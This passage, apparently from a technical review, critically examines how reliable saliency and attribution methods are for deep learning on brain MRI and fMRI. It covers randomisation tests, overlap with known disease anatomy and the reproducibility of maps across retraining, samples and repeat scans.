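Failing the test doesn't always discredit a method, because the result also depends on the images. If a single object stands on an empty background, the maps of a trained and a random network may both mark the object, since there is nothing else to mark. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks that avoid this by using images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object in the trained network and passed the modified test.

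### Randomisation tests on brain activity

Thomas and colleagues applied both randomisation tests to their three datasets. After 2,000 passes through the shuffled data, their networks matched the shuffled labels for 85.1%, 98.7% and 98.4% of the training maps, but their accuracy on validation data was close to chance, at 45.9%, 23.5% and 25%. Attributions from the gradient, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT SHAP changed most in both tests. SmoothGrad attributions also changed strongly when the labels were shuffled. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients did reasonably well, but Thomas and colleagues don't list LRP or input times gradient among the methods that did well in both tests.

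Guided backpropagation therefore failed on photographs and did well on brain activity. The two studies used different criteria. Thomas and colleagues compared each method with DeepLIFT and set no fixed standard for passing. They again used mutual information, which detects any relationship between two maps, including the shared magnitudes that come from multiplying by the same input. This puts methods such as input times gradient at a disadvantage. Smooth maps of brain activity also have fewer sharp outlines for guided backpropagation to reproduce. Whatever explains the difference, results on photographs don't establish how a method will perform on brain scans.

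Based on these results, Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP and Integrated Gradients in particular for understanding how the network decides, because these methods were faithful and did well under randomisation. For studying how brain activity relates to mental states, they recommend guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM for convolutional networks with ReLUs, and the gradient or SmoothGrad for other networks.

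For the journal version, *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) searched a larger set of network settings and stopped training earlier when it no longer helped. Mean accuracy was 89.3% for pain and rejection and 96.2% for movement, but only 77.8% for viewed images, down from 84.5%. They now refer to alignment with other evidence instead of biological plausibility, and they added a second reference, brain maps that the NeuroQuery software predicts from 13,459 published imaging studies. The main pattern held with both references. They no longer recommend LRP for understanding the network or SmoothGrad for studying the brain.

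Adding NeuroQuery as a second reference makes the comparison less dependent on one analysis of the same data. However, NeuroQuery could not separate left from right movements, so Thomas and colleagues had to combine them. In the maps for viewing faces, most methods marked the fusiform face area, as both references did. The linear model also marked parts of the superior temporal gyrus and the precuneus. The gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation included these areas, but DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP did not.

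The first half of the recommendation is reasonable, although the removal test favours these methods. The second half is weaker, because if the standard is agreement with a general linear model, a researcher could just run that model. Gradient maps also highlight suppressors, as the mathematical results showed. Thomas and colleagues advise always comparing attribution maps with standard analyses. They add that simpler models may be enough for studies of a few mental states in tens to a hundred people, as in their own datasets.

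### Maps that pass the test and miss the tumour

A randomisation test can show that a map doesn't depend on the network's weights, but not that the map is correct. For example, a program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator, and displayed the resulting noise as a map of the brain, would pass. Brain tumours provide a realistic case for checking whether a map is correct, because experts can outline them.

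In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, Asare (2026) trained six networks to classify two-dimensional MRI images as showing one of three types of tumour or no tumour. Their test accuracies were between 94.5% and 95.6%, though 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. Asare ran the model randomisation test on Grad-CAM maps of 20 images. Once the deeper layers had random weights, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.19 or lower for every network. Randomising only the final classification layer did not always lower the correlation as far; it was still 0.55 for one network and 0.43 for another.

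Asare had expert outlines of the tumour for 165 test images. The tumour covered 1.6% of the image on average, which is the share of attribution expected inside the outline by chance. Grad-CAM and the related methods Grad-CAM++ and EigenCAM placed between 0.25 and 6.2 times that share inside, so even the best combination of network and method left about 90% of the attribution outside. The highest point of the map fell inside the tumour in at most 25.5% of images. Integrated Gradients and LIME, which Asare tested on 40 and 20 images respectively, placed 1.4 to 3.0 times the chance share inside.

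These maps could still be faithful if the networks relied on something other than the tumour. Nearly all the images without a tumour came from one source collection, so a network could have learned to recognise the source. Asare checked this by blanking a fixed region, a test that doesn't depend on any attribution method. Blacking out everything outside the brain lowered the six networks' accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. When the brain was blanked instead, accuracy was between 26% and 40%, where chance is 25%.

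Retraining suggests that the background contains more information than the second figure implies. Asare trained simple classifiers on images with the brain blanked, using features from networks that had not been adapted to the tumour task, and the classifiers reached 84 to 89%. Some of that performance may come from the outline of the blanked area, which may show the direction of the slice. The background could therefore have served as a shortcut, but the trained networks lost little performance when it was removed, which indicates that they didn't need it.

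DINOv2-L gives the clearest evidence that the attribution map can be at fault, because the network responded to the tumour but its Grad-CAM maps did not show it. The maps passed the randomisation test, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.24, but placed only half the share of attribution expected by chance inside the tumour. On a subset of 40 images, 41.5% of the attribution was in the outer border. If that border is a tenth of the image wide on each side, it covers 36% of the area, so the maps were hardly more informative about position than a uniform map. Yet when Asare covered small patches of the same 40 images and measured how much the network's output fell, the share of the effect inside the tumour was four times that expected by chance.

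## Comparison with the known anatomy of disease

Unlike a brain tumour, dementia and most psychiatric conditions have no boundary that an expert can outline, so researchers usually compare attribution maps with what earlier studies found about the disease. Of the 75 imaging studies that Munroe and colleagues reviewed, 26 did not check their maps, 31 compared them only qualitatively, often with regions named in earlier papers, and 18 compared them quantitatively with a reference.

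### Relevance and the size of the hippocampus

Most of this work concerns Alzheimer's disease, which shrinks the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue early on. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) used 969 scans of 193 patients and 151 healthy people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American collection. They split the data by person, and their convolutional network classified 87.96% of the test scans correctly. They compared guided backpropagation with LRP under the β rule (β = 0).

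Both methods highlighted the hippocampus, the amygdala and nearby parts of the temporal lobe, along with some frontal and parietal areas. LRP gave much higher attribution scores to patients than to controls, while guided backpropagation gave the two groups similar scores. Böhle and colleagues consider this an advantage of LRP. However, LRP's relevance values add up to roughly the network's output score, so a control with an output of 0.2 for Alzheimer's disease must receive less total relevance than a patient with an output of 0.9, regardless of which regions receive it. The difference between the groups therefore shows that the network can tell them apart, which its accuracy had already shown.

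The correlation with hippocampal volume is more specific. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus had more LRP relevance there (r = −0.56). The correlation for guided backpropagation was 0.10. Guided backpropagation measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input, and its values were highest in people the network misclassified, probably because the output for them was near the classification threshold. There is little reason to expect this sensitivity to rise with tissue loss, so the low correlation doesn't show that guided backpropagation describes the network badly.

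Böhle and colleagues also varied β. The correlation weakened to −0.36 at β = 1, and they take this as a sign that low values of β are more meaningful neurobiologically. They were therefore using known anatomy to help choose the settings of the method it was supposed to test. Siegel and colleagues later found that rule sets with β = 0 often gave high scores to places far from the target region.

In *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) made the same comparison with more people. They used scans of 663 people from ADNI: 254 controls, 189 patients with Alzheimer's dementia and 220 with mild cognitive impairment, which here meant memory problems short of dementia. They trained the network to separate the controls from everyone else using maps of grey matter, corrected for age, sex, head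 size and scanner strength. When they tested it on 1,655 people from three other samples, the area under the ROC curve against controls was at least 0.91 for dementia and between 0.68 and 0.78 for mild cognitive impairment.

In one of these samples, hippocampal relevance correlated with hippocampal volume at −0.87. This is much stronger than in the earlier study, but the sample included healthy people as well as patients, and a wider range of volumes tends to strengthen a correlation. Relevance summed over the whole brain also correlated with hippocampal volume, at −0.62, as would be expected if people with a small hippocampus get a higher disease score and the score determines the total relevance. The baseline for the hippocampal correlation should therefore be −0.62, not zero. The hippocampal correlation also varied from −0.44 to −0.88 across ten networks that Dyrba and colleagues trained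 on overlapping parts of the data, although these networks were about equally good at detecting dementia.

Hippocampal volume alone separated dementia patients from controls about as well as the network did, with areas under the curve of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for the network. This makes it plausible that the network relied mainly on the hippocampus. It also means the network offered little beyond an existing measurement, as Dyrba and colleagues acknowledge.

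Dyrba and colleagues' best evidence for the maps doesn't depend on prior knowledge of the disease. Using a scan from only one healthy person, they halved the grey matter inside a cube 30 mm wide and moved the cube through the brain. The predicted probability of disease rose most in the areas that the average relevance map had highlighted. Relevance itself rose most when the cube just touched the border of those areas. They suggest that the network responds more to thinning than to an even loss of tissue, but the artificial edge of the cube could have had the same effect.

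### Overlap with a meta-analysis

*Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) compared whole maps, rather than the hippocampus alone, with a meta-analysis of 77 voxel-by-voxel studies. Those studies covered 3,817 people and did not use ADNI data. The classifier used scans of 250 patients and 252 controls from ADNI, with everything except grey matter removed. The best of the 32 network designs reached an accuracy of 87.25%, compared with 81.19% for a linear support vector machine.

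They averaged the maps of all 502 people, took absolute values, smoothed the result and applied a cut-off. They measured agreement with the *Dice coefficient*, which for two regions $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

The overlap score is 0 if the regions don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. For two regions of equal size, a score of 0.55 means that 55% of each lies inside the other. Wang and colleagues also made two simulated datasets by brightening the hippocampus in noisy copies of healthy scans, using scans of one person for one dataset and of 250 people for the other.

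| Map | Dice with meta-analysis | Smoothing used | Dice with hippocampus, one simulated brain | Dice with hippocampus, 250 simulated brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.550 | 4 mm | 0.703 | 0.804 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 | 8 mm | 0.593 | 0.763 |
| LRP, β = 0.5 | 0.502 | 7 mm | 0.581 | 0.766 |
| Support vector machine weights | 0.479 | 12 mm | 0.694 | 0.744 |

The values for the real scans are upper limits, because each is the best result from 850 combinations of smoothing and cut-off, selected by comparison with the meta-analysis. A researcher studying a disease that has no meta-analysis wouldn't know which combination to choose. The gap between Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM is too small to rank them. The simulations give a reference point for the 0.55, because no method scored much above 0.8 even when a single region in a known place was altered.

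The meta-analysis is also an imperfect reference. It pools the 773 locations that the studies reported, blurs each one and keeps the places where they cluster. It therefore shows where findings converge and can miss other tissue that the disease affects. A map that correctly included widespread mild shrinkage would score lower for it.

This may explain why a short follow-up by the same group, *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2025), reports a Dice coefficient of only 0.363 for the support vector machine's activation patterns. The low score is puzzling because, in theory, an activation pattern should resemble a voxel-by-voxel analysis more closely than the weights do. Shrinkage in different parts of the brain tends to occur together, so the pattern may have covered far more tissue than the reference. Different smoothing could also have lowered the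 score.

### Eleven methods and a test of usefulness

In *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared eleven attribution methods on two kinds of network, a convolutional ResNet and a vision transformer. They took networks already trained on photographs and retrained them on scans of 646 Alzheimer's patients and 2,108 controls from another American collection. Each network received a single slice from the middle of the brain, cut in one of three directions. The best single-slice network had a *balanced accuracy* (the average of its accuracies on patients and controls) of 78.7%. Combining the three slices raised this to 81.1%, and a network that used the whole volume reached 83.4%.

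Across the methods, the maps of the single-slice networks highlighted the ventricles, the hippocampus, the corpus callosum (the bundle of fibres connecting the two hemispheres) and the cingulate gyrus above it. The choice of slice partly determined which regions were highlighted. A front-to-back slice down the middle of the brain passes between the two hippocampi, so a network given only that slice can't use either of them.

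The ventricles change in Alzheimer's disease, but they also grow with age. The patients in the training data were on average five years older than the controls, and fewer of them were women. A network could therefore have used the ventricles partly to judge age, and the map would look just as plausible. Martin and colleagues raise this possibility.

They suggest treating attribution methods as reviewers who assess the same evidence, so that agreement between them adds weight. Several of the gradient-based methods produced similar maps, but these methods share most of their calculations, so they are far from independent. Agreement between the two architectures is more informative. On slices that show both hippocampi, the most salient 10% of pixels had a Dice coefficient of 0.67 between architectures for LIME and 0.64 for the plain gradient. The front-to-back slices showed little or no overlap.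 LIME has an advantage here because it scores whole patches. When it derives those patches from the image, two networks that score the same patch highly agree on every pixel in it.

Martin and colleagues also tested whether the maps could help predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia within three to four years. They averaged the scores in each person's map and gave the average to a second classifier, along with the person's age, sex, education, a genetic risk factor and a cognitive test score. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 55% by chance in their test group of 56 people.

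| Information given to the classifier | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Clinical data | 62.8% |
| Clinical data and mean saliency | 69.4% |
| Clinical data and the network's probability of Alzheimer's disease | 84.4% |
| All three | 86.1% |

The network's own output accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the map to that output gained only 1.7 percentage points, which is very little for a group of 56. The two rows with saliency also show the best of about 60 combinations of method, architecture and slice, apparently chosen on the same 56 people. Some combinations made the prediction worse. Even a larger gain would not have shown that the maps were anatomically correct, because an average over the brain contains no information about location.

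### Multiple sclerosis: finding the lesions

In multiple sclerosis, the immune system damages the insulation of nerve fibres and leaves lesions in the brain. Eitel, Soehler and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*, trained a network on T2-FLAIR scans of 76 patients and 71 controls. Because this dataset is small, they first trained the network to recognise Alzheimer's disease on 921 ADNI scans. Its balanced accuracy for multiple sclerosis was 87.04% on the 15% of people held out for testing. A simple classifier that used only the total volume of lesions reached 88.46%.

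With LRP's ε rule, lesions received 5.15% of the positive relevance across the test group and 9.71% in patients, although they covered only 0.41% of the volume in the training data. The network therefore seems to have relied disproportionately on lesions, but about 90% of the positive relevance in patients lay elsewhere, some of it in the thalamus, which multiple sclerosis is known to affect. Lesions beside the rear part of the ventricles received positive relevance, while those near the front of the ventricles, or away from them, often received none or counted against the diagnosis.

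Eitel and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to distinguish lesions by location. The maps could also have missed lesions that the network did use. Filling in only the lesions it seemed to ignore and checking whether its output changed would help settle this.

They filled in all the lesions at once, using the brightness of nearby healthy tissue, and retrained the network. Its balanced accuracy fell to 70.15%, and the relevance shifted towards the corpus callosum and other areas with few lesions. They see this as evidence that the network can also use changes outside lesions. That may be true, but patients had far more lesions to fill than controls, so the network could also have learned to recognise the filled patches. The patients were also about five years older on average, which is another possible explanation.

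Eitel and colleagues checked LRP against input times gradient and got very similar maps, but this is a weak check because the two methods are closely related mathematically. Their map of an untrained network is a more useful control. It showed only scattered voxels with tiny values, which suggests that the pattern around the ventricles came from training.

### Schizophrenia: seven networks, different maps

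The anatomy of schizophrenia is much less settled. Studies report subtle changes spread over frontal, temporal and deeper regions. In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) trained seven networks on scans of 101 patients and 91 controls. All seven averaged above 70% accuracy, with no significant difference between them, but their Grad-CAM maps differed greatly.

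Jelitzki and colleagues rejected four networks because too much of the attribution fell outside the brain, and a fifth because its maps were centred in much the same place for patients and controls. This assumes the maps were right, but in Asare's tumour study, one network's Grad-CAM maps put much of the attribution on the border of the image even though the network responded to the tumour.

For the two remaining networks, the researchers tested where the maps of patients and controls differed. The most significant 1% of voxels did not overlap at all between the two networks. The full significant areas did overlap, mainly in the right frontal lobe. The researchers consider this result plausible because earlier studies also report frontal changes, but those studies report changes in so much of the brain that many other results would have matched them too.

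Another problem with the group comparison is that Jelitzki and colleagues mapped evidence for schizophrenia in patients but evidence for health in controls. Because Grad-CAM discards negative totals, these two maps would differ even for the same scan. A significant difference between the groups' maps could therefore arise without a difference between their brains.

### How much agreement is worth

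If a network has learned the effects of a disease and the map describes the network correctly, the map should usually agree with the known anatomy. This agreement is weaker evidence if a faulty map would often agree too, as may be the case in Alzheimer's disease. The hippocampus lies against a fluid-filled extension of the lateral ventricle, and the ventricles expand as the surrounding tissue shrinks. A map that only follows the boundary between tissue and fluid will therefore mark roughly the right area, and may also differ between patients and controls.

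Suppose, using invented numbers, that a correct map would highlight the hippocampus 90% of the time and a map that follows edges would do so 60% of the time. Seeing the hippocampus highlighted then multiplies the odds that the map is correct by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and not seeing it multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The comparison can therefore be better at detecting failures than at confirming success. Researchers could estimate the second percentage by also comparing the reference with the output of an edge detector and with maps of networks that have random weights. If those agree with the reference almost as well, the agreement is weak evidence about the trained network. Agreement is also weak evidence when the reference is easy to match, such as the list of ageing regions in Siegel and colleagues' brain-age test.

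Disagreement between a map and the known anatomy is harder to interpret because the map may be wrong, the network may have learned a shortcut, or the network may have found an unknown effect. Böhle and colleagues show one patient with high relevance mainly in the frontal lobe, and they suggest that such differences could reflect subtypes of the disease. A researcher could test the map by altering the frontal tissue in the scan and checking whether the network's output changes. If it does, the researcher could then examine the same region in new patients from other hospitals, matched with controls for age and sex. Even if the effect appears in those patients, preprocessing may have created the cue, a concern raised in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*.

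Judging maps by known anatomy becomes circular when their purpose is discovery. Böhle and colleagues hope that LRP will reveal new markers of disease, and Dyrba and colleagues hope that relevance maps will help to distinguish types of dementia that lack clear criteria. But if researchers keep the methods, settings and networks whose maps match known anatomy, they will tend to discard the ones that would have shown something new. A method's success at the hippocampus also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, because the effect of disease there is strong and consistent, while an undiscovered effect is likely to be weaker or to occur in fewer patients.

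The diagnoses can introduce another circularity. Doctors diagnose multiple sclerosis partly from lesions on MRI, so a network trained on their diagnoses may just learn the rule behind its labels. This is less of a concern with Martin and colleagues' training data, because those diagnoses relied mainly on clinical and cognitive assessments.

Still, agreement with independent data makes some failures unlikely. Wang and colleagues' map overlapped with a meta-analysis of scans from other people, and it would be unlikely to overlap as much if its scores were scattered at random, if it were accidentally flipped or misaligned with the atlas, or if the edge of the image dominated it. The check is stricter if researchers name the expected regions before they see the map, as Dyrba and colleagues did.

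Repeated scans of the same person provide a more individual reference. Munroe and colleagues describe studies that took people who developed Alzheimer's disease and subtracted each person's later scan from the earlier one. Networks designed to generate an image of the disease's effects matched these difference maps much better than Guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients or class activation maps (which include Grad-CAM). The difference maps can include changes that no textbook lists, which reduces the circularity. However, they show all changes in the brain, including normal ageing, and a classifier may need only a small part of these for its diagnosis.

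## Repeating the analysis: retraining, resampling and rescanning

A map that supports a claim about a disease or about one patient should look much the same when someone repeats the analysis. Researchers can test this without an expert-drawn outline or a list of expected regions. If the map changes, what that means depends on what differed between the repetitions.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different map may mean |
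|---|---|---|
| Random start of training | People, scans, method | The new network uses other regions |
| Sample of people | Type of model, method | The model has learned chance features of its sample |
| Scan of the person | Network, method | The scan is noisy, or the brain has changed |
| Attribution method | Network, scan | The methods measure different quantities, or one of them is wrong |

### Measuring agreement

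*Spearman's rank correlation* compares the order of the regions in two maps and ignores the size of their scores. If $d_i$ is the difference between region $i$'s two ranks and none of the $n$ regions tie, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

With seven regions, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a rank correlation of 0.96. If the top region drops to sixth place and the others keep their order, the correlation is 0.46.

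The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) uses the scores themselves. For two maps with scores $a_i$ and $b_i$,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{1}{n s^2}\sum_i (a_i - m)(b_i - m),$$

where $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores from both maps together. Identical maps have an ICC of 1. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls when one map is stronger throughout. A map with mean zero has an ICC of 0.8 with a copy of itself at double strength. By a common convention, values below 0.4 are poor and values from 0.75 are excellent.

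Some studies count how many of the ten highest-scoring regions two maps share. The overlap expected by chance then depends on how many regions the atlas has. With 60 regions, two random lists of ten share 17% of their regions on average.

### Training the same network ten times

Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, used the same 969 ADNI scans as Böhle and colleagues. They trained one network design ten times to recognise Alzheimer's disease, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the scans. Balanced accuracy on the test scans averaged 86.74% and ranged from 83.06% to 90.12%.

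Eitel and Ritter then averaged each network's maps over the patients it had classified correctly. With guided backpropagation, only some of the ten average maps highlighted the hippocampus, and a few had high attribution in the cerebellum. The other methods varied in similar ways. The table gives the distance between average maps (the square root of the summed squared differences, after scaling each map to its maximum) and the overlap of the top ten regions. They ranked the regions by total absolute attribution, by the mean per voxel, and by the ratio of patients' attribution to controls'.

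| Method | Distance | Overlap, by total | Overlap, by mean | Overlap, by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 3,102 | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 2,930 | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| LRP | 2,241 | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 25,553 | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |

The overlaps are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that the averages include each network's comparison with itself. Without these self-comparisons, the lowest figure would be about 40%.

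The near-perfect overlap by total attribution is weak evidence that the maps are reproducible. Large regions such as the white matter and the cerebellum collect the most attribution because of their size, so even maps of pure noise would agree almost perfectly on this measure. The distances are also hard to compare between methods. Occlusion produces broad blobs, so many voxels contribute to the difference, whereas a speckled map has mostly small values. Occlusion is by far the worst method by distance, but its top regions overlap more than those of input times gradient.

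Eitel and Ritter prefer methods whose maps vary little between runs, which favours LRP and guided backpropagation. This preference assumes that the ten networks used the same regions. If they used different regions, a faithful method's maps should differ too. Stability is a doubtful reason to prefer guided backpropagation, because Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps of photographs hardly changed even when the network's weights were random. Maps that depend so little on the weights would be stable across retraining whatever the networks had learned.

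### Whether the network changed or only the map

Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research* (2024), tried to account for networks that learn different features. They trained a network from ten random starts on scans of 166 Alzheimer's patients and 512 healthy people from OASIS-3, another public collection. Two of the networks could give the same area of the same person's brain scores of opposite sign. Because both maps might be right, the researchers compared scores by rank within each map rather than by location in the brain. The ICC stayed below 0.5 for all six methods: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, Gradient SHAP, input times gradient and deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation).

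This evidence is weaker than it appears. An ICC calculated from ranked scores can be low just because one network's scores are larger throughout, a difference unrelated to anatomy. The networks also classified poorly, with an accuracy of 75%, when labelling everyone healthy would be right for 512 of the 678 people (76%). There is no particular reason to expect networks that have learned little about a disease to attribute it to the same regions.

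A more direct test is to alter the tissue that matters to one network and see whether another network's output changes. Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, did this with networks trained on ADNI maps of the probability that each voxel is grey matter. For each trained network, a program searched for a small, smooth set of voxels where raising this probability to 1, in effect restoring tissue, made the network classify patients as healthy.

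They summed each of these masks within 120 atlas regions and compared the regional totals by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two masks are distributed over the regions in the same proportions and 0 if they have no region in common.

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same network, different scans of one patient | 0.94 |
| Same network, different patients | 0.80 |
| Network retrained on the same data | 0.69 |
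| Network trained on a different part of the data | 0.65 |

Retraining a network therefore changed the result more than switching to another patient did. The comparison is rough because the first two rows use masks for single scans, while the last two use masks for the whole group, with different settings. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note in their later review that the networks' performance did not change.

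When the researchers applied one network's mask to another network trained on the same data, the second network still gave patients an average probability of 0.82 for Alzheimer's disease. A mask computed for the same network from a different collection of scans reduced that probability to less than 0.001. So the networks depended on different tissue, and the variation was not just noise in the maps. The search may exaggerate the difference, though, because it finds the change each network is most vulnerable to, not everything the network uses. Still, the top five regions for each of the five networks trained on different parts of the data included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus, the fold beside it.

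### Why equally accurate networks can differ

Redundancy is enough to produce this result. Suppose that the measured tissue loss in the left and right hippocampus is

$$x_1 = s + e_1, \qquad x_2 = s + e_2,$$

where $s$ is the loss common to both sides, with variance 1, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise with variance 0.1. One network outputs $x_1$ and another outputs $x_2$. Both outputs have a correlation of 0.95 with $s$, so the networks are equally accurate, but their weight maps, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, have nothing in common.

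More generally, if two linear models differ in their weights by $\Delta w$, the mean squared difference between their outputs is

$$\Delta w^{\top}\,\Sigma_x\,\Delta w,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Moving weight from one hippocampus to the other, $\Delta w = (-1, 1)$, gives 0.2. Adding the same weight to both, $\Delta w = (1, 1)$, gives 4.2. Training corrects the second kind of change because it affects the predictions a lot, but it has little reason to correct the first. Neighbouring voxels and connected regions are strongly correlated, so a brain scan offers a great many ways to shift weight at almost no cost.

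Using both sides would raise the correlation slightly, to 0.98, and a linear model with a penalty on squared weights would use both. Such a model has one best solution. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, refitted penalised linear models to the same people 20 times from random starts, and the weights had an ICC above 0.99. A deep network has many solutions of similar quality, and Eitel and Ritter suspect that each of their training runs ended in a different one.

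### Another sample of people

Random starts hardly affect penalised linear models, so refitting them to a new sample shows the effect of the sample alone. Tian and Zalesky used resting scans of 958 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project. They drew 400 unrelated people, split them into two groups of 200, fitted a model to each group and compared the weights. They repeated this 100 times. The models predicted test scores or sex from 70,500 functional connections between 376 regions. The table shows the averages for ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual values in the group the model was not fitted to.

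| Predicted quantity | Accuracy | ICC, weights | ICC, activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (reasoning) | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Crystallised intelligence (vocabulary) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Overall cognition | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Sex | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

For predicting cognition, then, two groups of 200 people produced largely unrelated weight maps. A penalty that sets most weights to zero made the maps even less reliable, with ICCs of 0.01 to 0.04. Doubling the groups to 400 people improved reliability only modestly. The scans can't be the only cause of the low reliability, since the same connections gave more reliable maps for predicting sex.

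Testing each connection separately gave t-values that were somewhat more reliable than the weights, but their ICC was still below 0.4 for cognition. After correction for multiple testing, only 12 to 18% of the groups had even one connection significantly related to a cognitive score.

Many earlier studies had reported much better agreement, but they compared models trained on overlapping groups. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their people. When Tian and Zalesky calculated agreement this way, the ICC was above 0.98 for the same kind of model that had scored so poorly when trained on separate groups. Dyrba and colleagues found a wide spread across ten networks trained on overlapping data, so the spread may be even wider across networks trained on new patients.

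Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 5,260 children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study in the United States. They predicted 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health, and split the children into halves from different scanning sites. The table gives average ICCs for kernel ridge regression, which is linear here, with about 2,630 children in each half.

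| Type of measure | Weights | t-values | Activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Personality | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Mental health | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The weights remained unreliable even with thousands of children. Activation patterns were more reliable with 200 children per half than the weights were with 2,630. A random forest, which is a nonlinear model, showed a similar contrast. For cognition, its activation patterns had an ICC of 0.76, while a standard measure of each connection's importance had an ICC of 0.01.

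The advantage of activation patterns needs some care. With a strong ridge penalty, the weights are nearly proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$, so the pattern (each connection's covariance with the model's output) is nearly proportional to

$$\Sigma_x\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma_x$ pulls the map towards the directions in which connectivity varies most between people, and these are much the same in any large sample. Part of the reliability may therefore come from how connections vary together rather than from their relation to the behaviour. If a single direction dominated completely, every pattern would be the same map with a plus or minus sign, and the ICC would be 1 or −1. This may explain why the transformation raised the average ICC in Tian and Zalesky's study but also made it vary far more between splits. For ridge regression on the cognitive measures, the ICC's standard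 deviation across splits rose from 0.04 to between 0.18 and 0.25.

A model's accuracy is some guide to the reliability of its maps. Across Chen and colleagues' 36 measures, kernel ridge regression had more reliable maps for the measures it predicted better, with a correlation between accuracy and reliability of 0.78 for activation patterns and 0.97 for weights. But the most accurate model for a given measure doesn't always have the most reliable map. For cognition, ordinary ridge regression was more accurate than the kernel version (0.25 against 0.16), but its activation patterns were slightly less reliable (0.68 against 0.75). Tian and Zalesky found a trade-off between accuracy and reliability when they changed the atlas. Going from 300 brain components to 15 raised the ICC of the weights from below 0.1 to above 0.3, but reduced accuracy by 9 to 45%.

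### Another attribution method

Attribution methods can agree closely with one another even when their results agree less well across samples. In *MAC-Net*, Rahman, Orka and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the cognitive scores of 6,500 children in the ABCD study from their brain activity during tasks. Together with age, sex and other personal variables, the network explained 17 to 28% of the variation in the scores. The researchers ranked the inputs by average absolute attribution under Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and input times gradient. The rank correlation was above 0.996 for every score and every pair of methods.

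The rankings shifted across the five folds, however, even though any two training sets shared one or two thirds of their children. The leading regions kept an average importance above zero in every fold, but almost any average of absolute values is above zero. Rahman, Orka and colleagues consider the broad spread of regions more reproducible than their order.

They also caution that the three methods all rely on gradients and use the same reference point, an input of zero. With this baseline, all three give $w_i x_i$ in a linear model, so they agree perfectly. The correlation of 0.996 therefore suggests that the network was close to linear over the range of the data, or that its departures from linearity averaged out across the children.

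### Another scan of the same person

If an attribution map describes something lasting about a person's brain, a new scan of that person should give a similar map. Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, tested this on ADNI participants. They trained a neural network to predict two clinical test scores, MMSE and ADAS-Cog13, from resting connectivity between 200 regions, then kept its weights fixed. The full dataset had 875 people, 132 of whom were held out for testing.

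They divided the brain into seven large-scale systems, such as the visual and limbic systems. For each person and each system $n$, a program set every connection involving that system to zero and recorded the change in the prediction:

$$I_n = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus n}).$$

This is occlusion applied to whole brain systems, and it ranks the seven systems for each person. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings.

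| Rankings compared | MMSE | ADAS-Cog13 |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one session | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Two visits by the same person | 0.609 | 0.616 |
| Visits by different people | 0.463 | 0.472 |

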